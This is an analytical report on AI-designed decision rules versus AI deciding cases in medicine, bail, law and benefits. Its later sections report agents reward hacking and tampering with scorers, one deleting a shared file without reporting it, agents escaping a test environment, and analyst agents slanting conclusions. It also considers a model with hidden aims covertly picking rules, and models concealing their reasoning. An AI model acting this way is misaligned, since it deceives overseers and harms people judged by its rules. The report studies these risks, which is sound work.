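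Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the rule it found, which is only a few lines long. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, so it scores −3. A machine with 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free has shares of 0.1 and 0.8 and scores about −9. The first machine is the better choice, because the job would leave the second with 18 processors but only 2 gigabytes of memory.

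Google reported in May 2025 that the rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Engineers preferred it to a neural network because it performed better and was easier to understand, predict, fix and deploy.

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to evolve a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The best program has 59 lines, with instructions such as firing the main engine if the craft is high up and falling too fast. It earned a lower average reward than a neural network trained on about the same number of simulated steps (144 compared with 214). But it landed successfully more often, in 70% of attempts compared with 60%, so its failures seem to have been worse.

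The difference in landings is weak evidence. Guo and colleagues give no margin of error for the 70%, and scored each program on ten flights. If the success rates also come from ten flights, the program landed only one more time than the network. The study's result about feedback is clearer. With about 45 calls to the model, a method that told it how its programs had failed reached an average reward of 67, while two methods that gave it less information stayed below 10.

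In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs to control hot steel rolling, also in simulation. The best program earned 35% more reward than a simple handwritten one. An automatic checker proved that all 174 programs had key safety properties, such as staying within limits on the actions they could choose. But the proofs did not cover limits on force or torque, which the best program broke 13 times in 81 test cases and the handwritten one broke four times. The best program also stalled under unfamiliar conditions, and none of the proven properties required it to keep making progress. Siboni and colleagues got better results by keeping several programs and using the simulator to choose one for each job.

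### What the model adds and what the data add

AgentScore gives the best estimate of how much data checks help. Removing them lowered its mean AUROC from 0.71 to 0.59. The choice of model mattered much less. GPT-4o and the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 did only slightly worse than GPT-5.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested the value of the model's suggestions by giving its approved lines to older methods. FasterRisk improved from 0.68 to 0.69, and Optimal Checklists from 0.62 to 0.65. The lines helped, but neither method matched AgentScore, so how AgentScore assembles them seems to matter too. A simple method that picked lines from the same pool averaged 0.53, which is hard to believe because every line in the pool should have reached about 0.60 by itself. The paper counts some failed runs as 0.5, which may partly explain the low average and may also exaggerate AgentScore's lead over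 other methods.

With thousands of records, then, a model adds little accuracy over standard algorithms. It mainly helps by producing conditions that doctors recognise, in a form they can use, much as Dawes relied on experts to choose which facts to use and which way each should count. With only a few records, the model's knowledge can improve accuracy a lot, as Qiu and colleagues found. But the hospitals that gain most from the model's help, those with few records, are also the least able to find mistakes in its rule. If a rule is right about 15 of 20 patients, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

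None of these studies tested a rule in live decisions about patients or defendants, and none used defendants' records. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe their checklists as research artefacts that are not for clinical use, and they did not check them for bias. All the studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, so current models may design better rules. Google's scheduling rule is the only one with results from real use, and Google could measure its effect across a huge number of jobs. A hospital could start by scoring patients with a new checklist alongside its current score, without acting on the new result, and then compare both with patients' outcomes. It would still need a trial to find out whether using the checklist improves care.

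## How well frontier models decide single cases

Whether a hospital or court should use a simple rule also depends on how well a frontier model would decide the cases itself. The clearest success so far is in law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute that 61 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The model followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

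### Applying the law to a car accident

In the invented case, a woman is severely injured in a crash while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies. In some versions, the judge follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, the judge follows a standard and applies the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann, who designed the experiment, took that to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people seemed to deserve more sympathy.

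GPT-5 chose the correct state every time under both the rule and the standard. Weighting each version of the case equally, judges followed the rule about 77% of the time and the standard about 45%. This suggests that people won't always apply even a one-sentence rule exactly. The figures are rough because there were only about eight judges per version. The judges also had just 50 minutes and no clerks.

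Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been legitimate decisions. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard always points to the state where both people lived, since a court may also consider facts such as where the victim received treatment. The judges may also have wanted the victim to receive full compensation. They applied the Kansas limit in 31% of cases, although the designers' reading of the law called for it in 46%. Unlike the rule based on where the accident happened, a standard leaves some room for that kind of judgement.

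The experiment also tests a different skill from the one most decisions in medicine and bail require. GPT-5 had to match a long file to a legal doctrine, and the file contained everything it needed. Even a careful reader of a defendant's file can't always predict whether he will return to court. The result is therefore better evidence that a model could check the four conditions for the European city's rent grant than that it could predict who will miss court.

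### Why following the law is not simply better

In an earlier experiment, the model's strictness was less clearly a success. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the same appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had decided in previous studies. The appeal was based on a real war-crimes case. A court had convicted the defendant of aiding atrocities committed by an army he supported, and the main question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at those crimes.

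Some participants read a precedent that required this proof, and others read one that did not. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal, a difference that was not supposed to affect the verdict. When precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. About 91% of the students upheld it, but only about 40% of the judges did. Across the experiment, precedent influenced the model and the students. The judges responded to the defendant's character instead, though none of them mentioned it in their written reasons.

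Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was a better judge than the professionals. They argue that this would imply law students are also better judges than professionals, because the students decided in much the same way as GPT-4o. They add that judges who depart from a rule may be preventing an outcome most people would find unjust, and that this can help the public accept the law. There is no agreed answer key that would show whether the judges or the model decided this appeal better.

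The comparison with students is the weaker part of the argument, because students could be better than judges at following precedent and still be worse at most of the job. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also resembles the students less than GPT-4o did. Its rate of upholding convictions differed from theirs by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for GPT-4o. Its gap from the judges was even larger, at about 60 points, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. The two models' results are not strictly comparable, because Gemini read the full documents while GPT-4o had to work from summaries of the longest ones.

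The point about unjust outcomes is harder to dismiss, because a court may want a decision-maker that shows mercy in the right cases. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too, but the defendant's character still made no clear difference. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond the formal law. It upheld the conviction as before and gave policy reasons for doing so. If lawmakers want remorse to count in a points score, they can add a line for it and choose how many points it is worth.

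Posner and Saran suggest that AI could resolve some low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. Those are also the disputes for which a short written rule works best. A model's main advantage there would be reading the documents quickly.

### Setting bail

The law usually leaves more to judgement when a judge sets bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the language model Llama 3 on cases from their Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score. Both Llama 3 and the assessment recommended harsher decisions than the judges made, so neither improved on the judges in this comparison. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so its result is weak evidence about how a frontier model would decide.

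A newer model would still have to weigh unnecessary bail against missed court dates. A points score makes that choice visible in its printed cut-off. If a court asks a model only whether to set bail, the model applies its own cut-off, which the court can estimate only by studying many answers. The court could instead ask for the probability that the defendant will miss court and choose the cut-off itself. It would then have to check that the probabilities are calibrated, and it still couldn't observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court.

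### Advising doctors

Most tests of language models in medicine have used written cases, which leave out many of the difficulties of real care (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Even with written cases, a doctor who takes a model's advice can do better on average but worse on particular patients. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors on questions about skin conditions, collecting 736 pairs of decisions. The model cited passages from medical sources, but some of its answers and citations were wrong, which the invitation did not tell the doctors. The advice made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on the model when they should not have.

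An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a doctor working alone decides 70 of 100 patients' cases correctly and a model decides 86 correctly, roughly this model's accuracy on the questions the researchers drew from. If the doctor always accepts the model's advice, she also gets 86 right. But if she would have been right on her own in eight of the 14 cases the model gets wrong, those eight patients are worse off because she had the model's help, even though 24 others are better off.

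A hospital that expects doctors to catch a model's mistakes is relying on them to save those eight patients. It could test whether doctors catch the mistakes by giving them some cases in which the model is known to be wrong, as the skin study did. The same test would be useful for a points score, since doctors may also trust a score too much.

Language models also cannot account for facts they are not given. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, two pharmacists checked 213 prescriptions with and without help from a small Qwen model. They did better with its help, but each had only one or two years' experience, so senior pharmacists might gain less. The model received each prescription without the patient's allergies, kidney function or earlier medicines. A stronger model with the same inputs could not have detected that a dose was too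 high for a patient with failing kidneys.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's prescription pilot involves real patients. Someone who already has a prescription chooses the medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctors working for Doctronic, which runs the system, are supposed to check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system would then work alone and call a clinician only when its own rules required one.

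Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The approximate counts per 100 requests below are converted from its percentages.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | 4 |
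| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Passed the request to a doctor | The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 19 |
| Passed the request to a doctor | The doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

These are good results for a new system, and most of the disagreements were about too much caution. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and both doctors could agree on an unsafe renewal.

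Nonalgorithmic cites later company data, obtained by local journalists, on 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. That is far below the 72% it had earlier recommended for renewal, although the two figures may measure different things. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI about safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they were more than 2% of its completed requests. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

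Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still reviewing the AI's work, so the safety record largely reflects the AI and doctors working together. The sample is also small. If 600 renewals caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 200.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. It also reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

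The main medical worry is missing information. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid problems, require blood tests for safe use. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who found nothing in the public documents showing that the system can access test results or doctors' notes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system passes some requests to a doctor because the patient needs a new test. But if it can't access the old results, it may have to rely on what the patient remembers.

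The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers a state requirement for access to health records. It compares the system's information with what clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also renew a medicine without looking up every test.

It would also be useful to compare the AI with a simple rule. A clinic could write a protocol under which a nurse renews levothyroxine if the last blood test was recent and normal and the patient reports no new symptoms or medicines. A nurse who couldn't find the test result would know that she couldn't complete the protocol. The published results compare the AI's recommendations with doctors' opinions, so they can't show whether the AI does better than a protocol like this.

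### Asking about the same case again

Two patients with the same CURB-65 items always get the same score, but language models have often given inconsistent answers to identical questions. In a 2025 study that Posner and Saran cite, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide hypothetical legal disputes. Some models gave different answers to the same question, worded identically, for as many as half of the questions, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

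GPT-5 did much better on the car accident. It read each of the eight versions 25 times and never changed its answer within a version. Changing personal details, such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer, made no difference. When Posner and Saran reworded the instructions to tell the model that it was in an experiment and should consider sympathy, it still followed the law every time.

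This suggests that inconsistency on clear cases is declining as models improve, but the experiment used only one dispute. Close cases are harder. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 patients clearly should or should not go to hospital. If a model always gives the same answer for those 950 but is equally likely to say yes or no for the other 50, asking about everyone twice would change only about 25 answers. The model would look 97.5% consistent, yet chance would decide the outcome for the 50 close cases. A hospital could ask the model about each patient several times and send those with mixed answers to a doctor.

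A small change in the role a model is given can also affect its judgment. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character made no clear difference when GPT-4o acted as a judge, but it did when Posner and Saran asked the model to assess the same ruling as a legal scholar. With newer models, changing only the randomness setting sometimes changed whether the defendant's character mattered. A court that tested a model with one set of instructions would therefore have to test it again after rewriting them.

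Current frontier models are still somewhat inconsistent outside law. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up quickly under such a test, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would be right on five tries in a row only 86% of the time.

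The exam is not a medical test, and problems with images caused most of the wrong answers. Its single-try figure is the better guide to how many mistakes a model would make if it judged each patient once. The stricter figure matters more for fairness, because similar patients should get similar answers, and for appeals, where someone may submit the same facts again.

People are inconsistent too, as the Texas bail rulings showed. In Utah, when the first doctor disagreed with a renewal, the second usually agreed with the AI. A frontier model may already be more consistent than the people it would replace. A written score would be more consistent than either, provided everyone records the facts the same way.

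### What better models would fix

Some of the worst results came from models that are now out of date. In the car-accident experiment, GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never the rule. It seemed to treat the law of the state where both people lived as always correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not make that mistake, and Llama 3's harshness on bail may also be weak evidence about current models.

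However, GPT-4.1 followed the law in only 50% of runs, compared with 90% for the older GPT-4o. A court therefore could not assume that a newer version would decide its cases better.

A supplier may also change a system on purpose. After doctors found some of the Utah system's decisions too cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines. Of every 28 requests that the AI passed to a doctor, about 19 needed a doctor's review and nine did not. A less cautious version might also approve some of the 19, and the first five months of results would not show how many. If a clinic loosened a written protocol instead, its doctors could read the change before it took effect.

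Better models also won't let people read in advance how a case will be decided. Anyone can confirm that CURB-65 ignores a patient's name by looking at its five items. To learn whether a model ignores the name, a hospital has to change names in many records and compare the answers, then do the same for addresses, accents in transcribed conversations and anything else that should not matter. Such tests can find problems but cannot rule out those that nobody thought to test for.

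A model's written reasons may become less useful for this purpose as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

Letting a model decide each case also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and insurance. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who found that responsibility for an automated renewal could be spread among the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms limit damages and require patients to settle disputes individually through private arbitration, although Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. Utah's draft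 law would make whoever controls such a system liable for malpractice, so lawmakers can fix at least part of this problem without a better model.

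## What can go wrong when a capable model chooses the rule

When several rules predict equally well, a model that proposes one of them also chooses whom the rule affects. Suppose a benefits agency has time to investigate 200 of every 1,000 claims, and 100 of the 1,000 contain serious errors. A frontier model finds two checklists that each flag 200 claims and catch 60 of the 100 with errors. The checklists tie on every measure based on those totals, but they flag different people.

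| | Rule B flags | Rule B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A flags | 120 | 80 |
| Rule A does not flag | 80 | 720 |

The choice between checklists A and B determines whether the agency investigates the 80 people flagged only by A or the 80 flagged only by B. If the first group is mostly self-employed people and the second is mostly single parents, the choice also determines which of them face more investigations. The agency cannot use its accuracy figures to make this choice. If the model reports only one of the checklists, it has made the choice for the agency.

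Both checklists belong to the same Rashomon set. Each is wrong about 180 people (40 missed errors and 140 false alarms), so they could have disagreed about as many as 360.

### How unequal equally accurate rules can be

In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) measured how differently such rules can treat two groups. They used a solver that finds the rule with the largest gap between the groups, within limits on the rule's length and errors. In one data set, on credit-card defaults in Taiwan, the most accurate points scores with up to 15 weights ranged from one that predicted default 16 percentage points more often for women than for men to one that predicted it 6 percentage points more often for men.

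These scores were almost exactly as accurate as the best one. Langlade and colleagues allowed a score to make more errors than the best one only by up to 1% of the gap between the best score's errors and the errors from giving everyone the more common prediction. Suppose the best score misclassifies 75 of 500 customers, and predicting that nobody defaults would misclassify 110. The limit is then 75.35 mistakes, so every score in the set makes exactly 75.

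The range would probably be narrower in practice. The solver searched for the extremes in samples of 500 customers and measured the gap on the same customers, so part of each extreme is likely due to chance. The results also varied a lot from sample to sample.

Shorter scores left less room for choice. No score with nine or fewer weights met the 1% limit. At a looser limit of 5%, scores with 15 weights ranged from predicting default 19 points more often for women to 8 points more often for men. The shorter scores ranged from 10 points more often for women to 2 points more often for women. They ruled out the most unequal treatment of women, but on average they also ruled out equal treatment. In the COMPAS data from Florida, every score with five weights that met a 20% limit predicted reoffending at least 19 points more often for African-Americans than for everyone else.

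Decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches can merge, still varied widely in their gap between women and men, even with only four questions. The gap ran from 27 points more predicted defaults for women to 18 points more for men. But each question in these diagrams can combine many facts, so few people could apply them by hand. Limiting a designer's freedom requires questions that are simple as well as few.

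An ordinary algorithm also has to pick one rule from the set, usually by a fixed criterion such as the fewest errors. A frontier model's choice can also depend on what it learned in training and on how someone worded the request.

### Bias in the scoring rules that models write

Several research groups have asked models to write short programs that score people, a task close to designing a points score. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hiring, college admissions and priority for medical treatment. The request listed inputs such as gender and race and did not mention fairness. A program counted as biased if it gave different scores to different groups, such as men and women.

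The average bias rate was 64% when the models wrote the program straight away and 40% when they reasoned first. Programs for medical priority had the highest rates, at 81% without reasoning and 54% with it.

The effect of reasoning varied between models. With reasoning, the rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 56% to 7%, while the rate for the smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 60% to 64%. A model could also reason about fairness and still write an unfair program. In one example, the model reasoned that it should avoid disadvantaging any group, then wrote a line that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

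These rates may overstate the problem. The measure counts any difference between groups as bias, including a program that gives uninsured patients a higher priority, though some people would defend that priority. The models were also much smaller than frontier models, with at most 32 billion parameters.

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, had four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, write programs for 343 tasks such as deciding who qualifies for a social benefit or a licence. Between 28% and 61% of the programs were biased, depending on the model. In one of the paper's illustrations, a program for assessing whether someone is suitable to be a journalist rejects anyone who is transgender, regardless of what they studied.

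Asking for reasoning did not help here. When Rabbi and colleagues told the models to think step by step and make sure the condition was fair, GPT-3.5's rate rose from 61% to 73% and another model's from 40% to 56%, while the other two barely changed. The models and tasks differ from those of Sun and colleagues, so it is unclear which result would hold for a current frontier model. An agency would have to test the model it plans to use.

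*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) is the study closest to criminal justice. GPT-4o and Gemini each wrote 100 programs to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, and could choose which facts to use. The researchers then changed one protected attribute at a time in the defendants' records, and called a program biased if the change altered its prediction for more than 10% of defendants.

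| Protected attribute | Biased programs, GPT-4o | Biased programs, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 82% | 75% |
| Sex | 74% | 69% |
| Race | 7% | 20% |

The models seem to have learned to avoid race much more than sex or age. Using age is not always a mistake, as the two-item bail score shows. But a legislature should decide whether age may count, and in most of these programs that decision had already been made.

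GPT-4o's bias depended heavily on how Chen and colleagues worded the request. When they told it which attribute was protected, the bias rate for that attribute fell to zero on all three data sets they used. But when they asked it which facts it needed before showing it the available ones, the rate for race in the COMPAS data rose from 7% to 80%. A court can therefore expect a very different rule if it names the protected attributes.

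A rate of zero means only that changing the attribute by itself rarely or never changes the answer. A rule that leaves out race can still treat racial groups very differently if it counts arrests or changes of address, and AgentScore has no fairness constraint to prevent this. Such bias is also harder to see than an explicit one. For example, one of the credit scores that Langlade and colleagues print has a line that adds two points for being female.

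### When the request favours an answer

The person asking for a rule may already have a conclusion in mind. A hospital manager who needs free beds might ask a model for a score that shows most pneumonia patients can safely go home. Studies of AI agents that analyse data suggest how much such a request can affect the result.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on a task from an earlier project. In that project, 73 teams of researchers had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

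With a neutral request, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two of 20 runs. When the researchers told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reported support in 18 of 20. Codex changed much less, from three runs to five.

Slanting the request hardly changed Claude Code's estimates. It mostly changed how Claude Code drew a conclusion from them. Half of its reports under the neutral request cited a test it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and statistically significant, compared with only two of 20 under the slanted request. Without a fixed test, it could present similar mixed results as support.

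Simply telling the agents that they were researchers who believed in the hypothesis had no clear effect in this study. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) did find an effect, using the immigration question and three others, including whether coffee is good for health. Each agent received a short statement of belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. On all four questions, agents tended to report results that fitted the belief they were given. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

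The studies may differ because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one it chose to report. Miao and colleagues found that agents with opposing beliefs started with nearly identical results, which drifted apart as the agents chose what to try next. The choice of which estimate to report then widened the gap. At one point, two agents had almost the same negative estimate. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and looked for a model that would remove them.

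Designing a rule also involves trying many candidates and reporting one. The designer decides which outcome to predict, which patients to leave out and where to put the cut-off, and each decision can move the result towards what the manager wants. A reviewer who sees only the finished work may find nothing wrong. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the reports passed a review by another AI system. For 78% of a sample of 40 reports, most of the human experts who read the summary found no major error. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone who disliked an answer could easily ask again.

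Milder pressure may have less effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 AI analyses of three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often agents reported support for it. But the share reporting support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents strongly encouraged to find it than among agents told the hypothesis was implausible. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected more than half of the runs by agents encouraged to find support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

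In one respect, a rule is easier to check than the hypothesis tests these agents ran. If a slanted request leads to a score that misses many deaths, the hospital can discover this by trying the score on other patients' records. That check would not reveal a slant that only affected which of several equally accurate scores the model proposed, and the written account of the work may not reveal it either. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared AI analysts' code with their reports and found choices that appeared only in the code, which it calls "silent decisions". For a medical score, such a choice might be dropping every patient who moved to another hospital.

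### Cheating on the validation score

Even if nobody wants a particular answer, a designer trying to improve a score may find a way to raise it without improving the rule. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents do this on ordinary tasks.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
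|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The test also counts tampering with the program that scores the work.

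According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also found models breaking the rules of its tests without being prompted to cheat. It treats the rates it found as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

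A hospital could create the same incentive by asking an agent for the five-item pneumonia score with the highest AUROC on a set of validation records. If the agent can open the file that records which of those patients died, it can fit the score to those outcomes. A high AUROC would then be little evidence of how well the score predicts deaths among new patients.

The agent could also use facts that nobody will have when the score is needed. Doctors order a blood-gas test when a patient is struggling to breathe, so in records of whole hospital stays, patients with several such tests die more often. An item for two or more blood-gas tests would therefore raise the AUROC. But almost no patient has had two tests on arrival, so the item would hardly ever add points then. NIST, the American standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for a similar problem in AI testing, where an agent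 solves a task with information that would not be available in the real setting the test imitates. AgentScore's kidney checklist may have accidentally benefited from something like this.

An agent can also raise the score without breaking any rules, by testing many checklists and reporting the best one. Suppose it tests 100 checklists on the same 200 patients, and each would be right for about 75% of patients in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best will be right for about 83% of these 200 on average, by luck. With 10,000 patients, luck would add only about one percentage point. Real checklists overlap, which reduces the effect, but a small hospital should still be especially suspicious of a good score after a long search.

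Gray Swan's rates do not measure how often an agent would do any of this. None of the examples above involves designing a rule for a hospital or court, and an agent's opportunities depend on how the hospital sets up the work. AgentScore's language model cannot read individual patients' outcomes, so it has far fewer opportunities than an agent with full access to the records and the scoring program. For an agent with that access, the choice of model could matter a lot, since the highest rate in the table is almost 80 times the lowest.

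### The same mistake in many places

If a hundred hospitals all ask the same frontier model to design their scores, many may make the same mistake, whereas they would make different mistakes if each designed its own.

Suppose a hundred hospitals each use a score that has a 5% chance of overlooking patients with weak immune systems. If the hospitals design their scores independently, about five will have the flaw, and someone who compares the scores will see that the others handle these patients differently. If the flaw comes entirely from a shared designer, there is a 95% chance that no hospital has it and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed scores is the same, but if every score is flawed, no hospital has a better one to compare with.

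Shared mistakes are also worse for people who would otherwise get a second chance. If five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers and their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one reliable borrower in 100,000. If their rules make the same mistakes, all five will refuse one in ten.

The evidence is mixed on how similar different models' work is. In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues compared the statistical models built by Claude Code, Codex and human teams on a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The two agents' models had a typical overlap of 0.55 with each other, but only 0.38 and 0.45 with the human teams'. When the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both got results that differed from the human teams' in the same direction. GPT-4o and Gemini also had similar patterns of bias on the COMPAS data, although different companies made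 them. Buying from a second supplier may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

On the other hand, Claude Code tried about three times as many statistical models per run as the human teams, and its models were about as varied as theirs. Rabbi and colleagues found that when programs favoured one race, the favoured race differed between models. Hospitals also have different patients, so the same designer may produce different scores for different hospitals. None of these studies compared the rules that one model would write for many institutions.

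A hundred scores designed by one frontier model could look different and still share the same flaw, and each might be read by only a few people. Hospitals across England already share CURB-65, so any flaw in it affects patients across the country, but thousands of doctors know its five items and researchers have tested it many times. Letting the model decide cases would not avoid the problem, because every hospital using it would share its mistakes, and an update could introduce a new mistake at all of them on the same day.

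### A model with aims of its own

The problem is harder if the model has acquired an aim of its own beyond the task and chooses the rule to advance it. For example, it might favour conditions that send more patients to clinics using its developer's products.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce broader misbehaviour of this kind. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports tests in which contaminating 1% to 5% of the data was enough to trigger dishonesty in other domains. Neither result concerns rule design, so the risk that a model would secretly choose a rule to serve a long-term aim is an inference from how models have behaved in other settings.

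The studies of AI analysts make the inference more plausible, because they show that such a choice could be hard to detect. In those studies, an agent with a stated belief could usually reach its preferred conclusion through an analysis that reviewers accepted. A model with a hidden aim could likewise pick the rule in the Rashomon set that suited its aim and give sound medical reasons for each line.

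An agency can reject a harmful rule without knowing why the model produced it. A checklist that flags too many single parents does the same damage whether the cause is biased training data, a slanted request or a hidden aim in the model. The cause matters more for predicting what will go wrong next. Accidental errors may fall on different groups in different projects, while a model with a hidden aim would skew its rules in the same direction each time, and might do so mainly where it expected nobody to check.

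### How much control a short rule gives

Counting the possible rules gives an upper limit on what such a model could control. Suppose the benefits agency writes a list of 50 conditions, and the model chooses four for a checklist with a fixed cut-off. The number of possible checklists is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 230,300.

A single yes-or-no decision involves one bit of choice, and each extra bit doubles the number of options. Eighteen bits cover 262,144 options, so picking one of these checklists takes slightly under 18 bits. A model that itself makes a yes-or-no decision on each of 10,000 claims makes 10,000 bits of choice.

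The difference matters if the model tries to get particular results for particular people. Suppose it has a list of 30 claimants and tries to get the agency to investigate some of them and leave the others alone. There are about 1.07 billion ways to divide 30 people into these two groups, and 230,300 checklists can produce at most about one in 4,700 of them. For most of these divisions, no checklist would give all 30 people the intended result. The model would also need the claimants' details months before they applied. A model that decides the claims could give each of the 30 the intended result when their claim arrived.

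Testing reduces both numbers. If only one checklist in 100 is accurate enough for the agency to accept, a model designing the checklist has 2,303 to choose from, or just over 11 bits. If the agency would notice a model that decided more than 5% of cases wrongly, a model deciding the cases could still choose which 500 of the 10,000 to get wrong, a choice of about 2,860 bits.

The limit is much weaker if the model also writes the conditions. Choosing any six of AgentScore's 7.6 trillion possible conditions can encode about 247 bits. That is still far below 10,000, but a condition can now be narrow enough to pick out one person, such as an exact date of birth combined with a street. A reader would probably question that condition, but an odd range for the ratio of two blood tests could single out a patient just as well and seem medically plausible.

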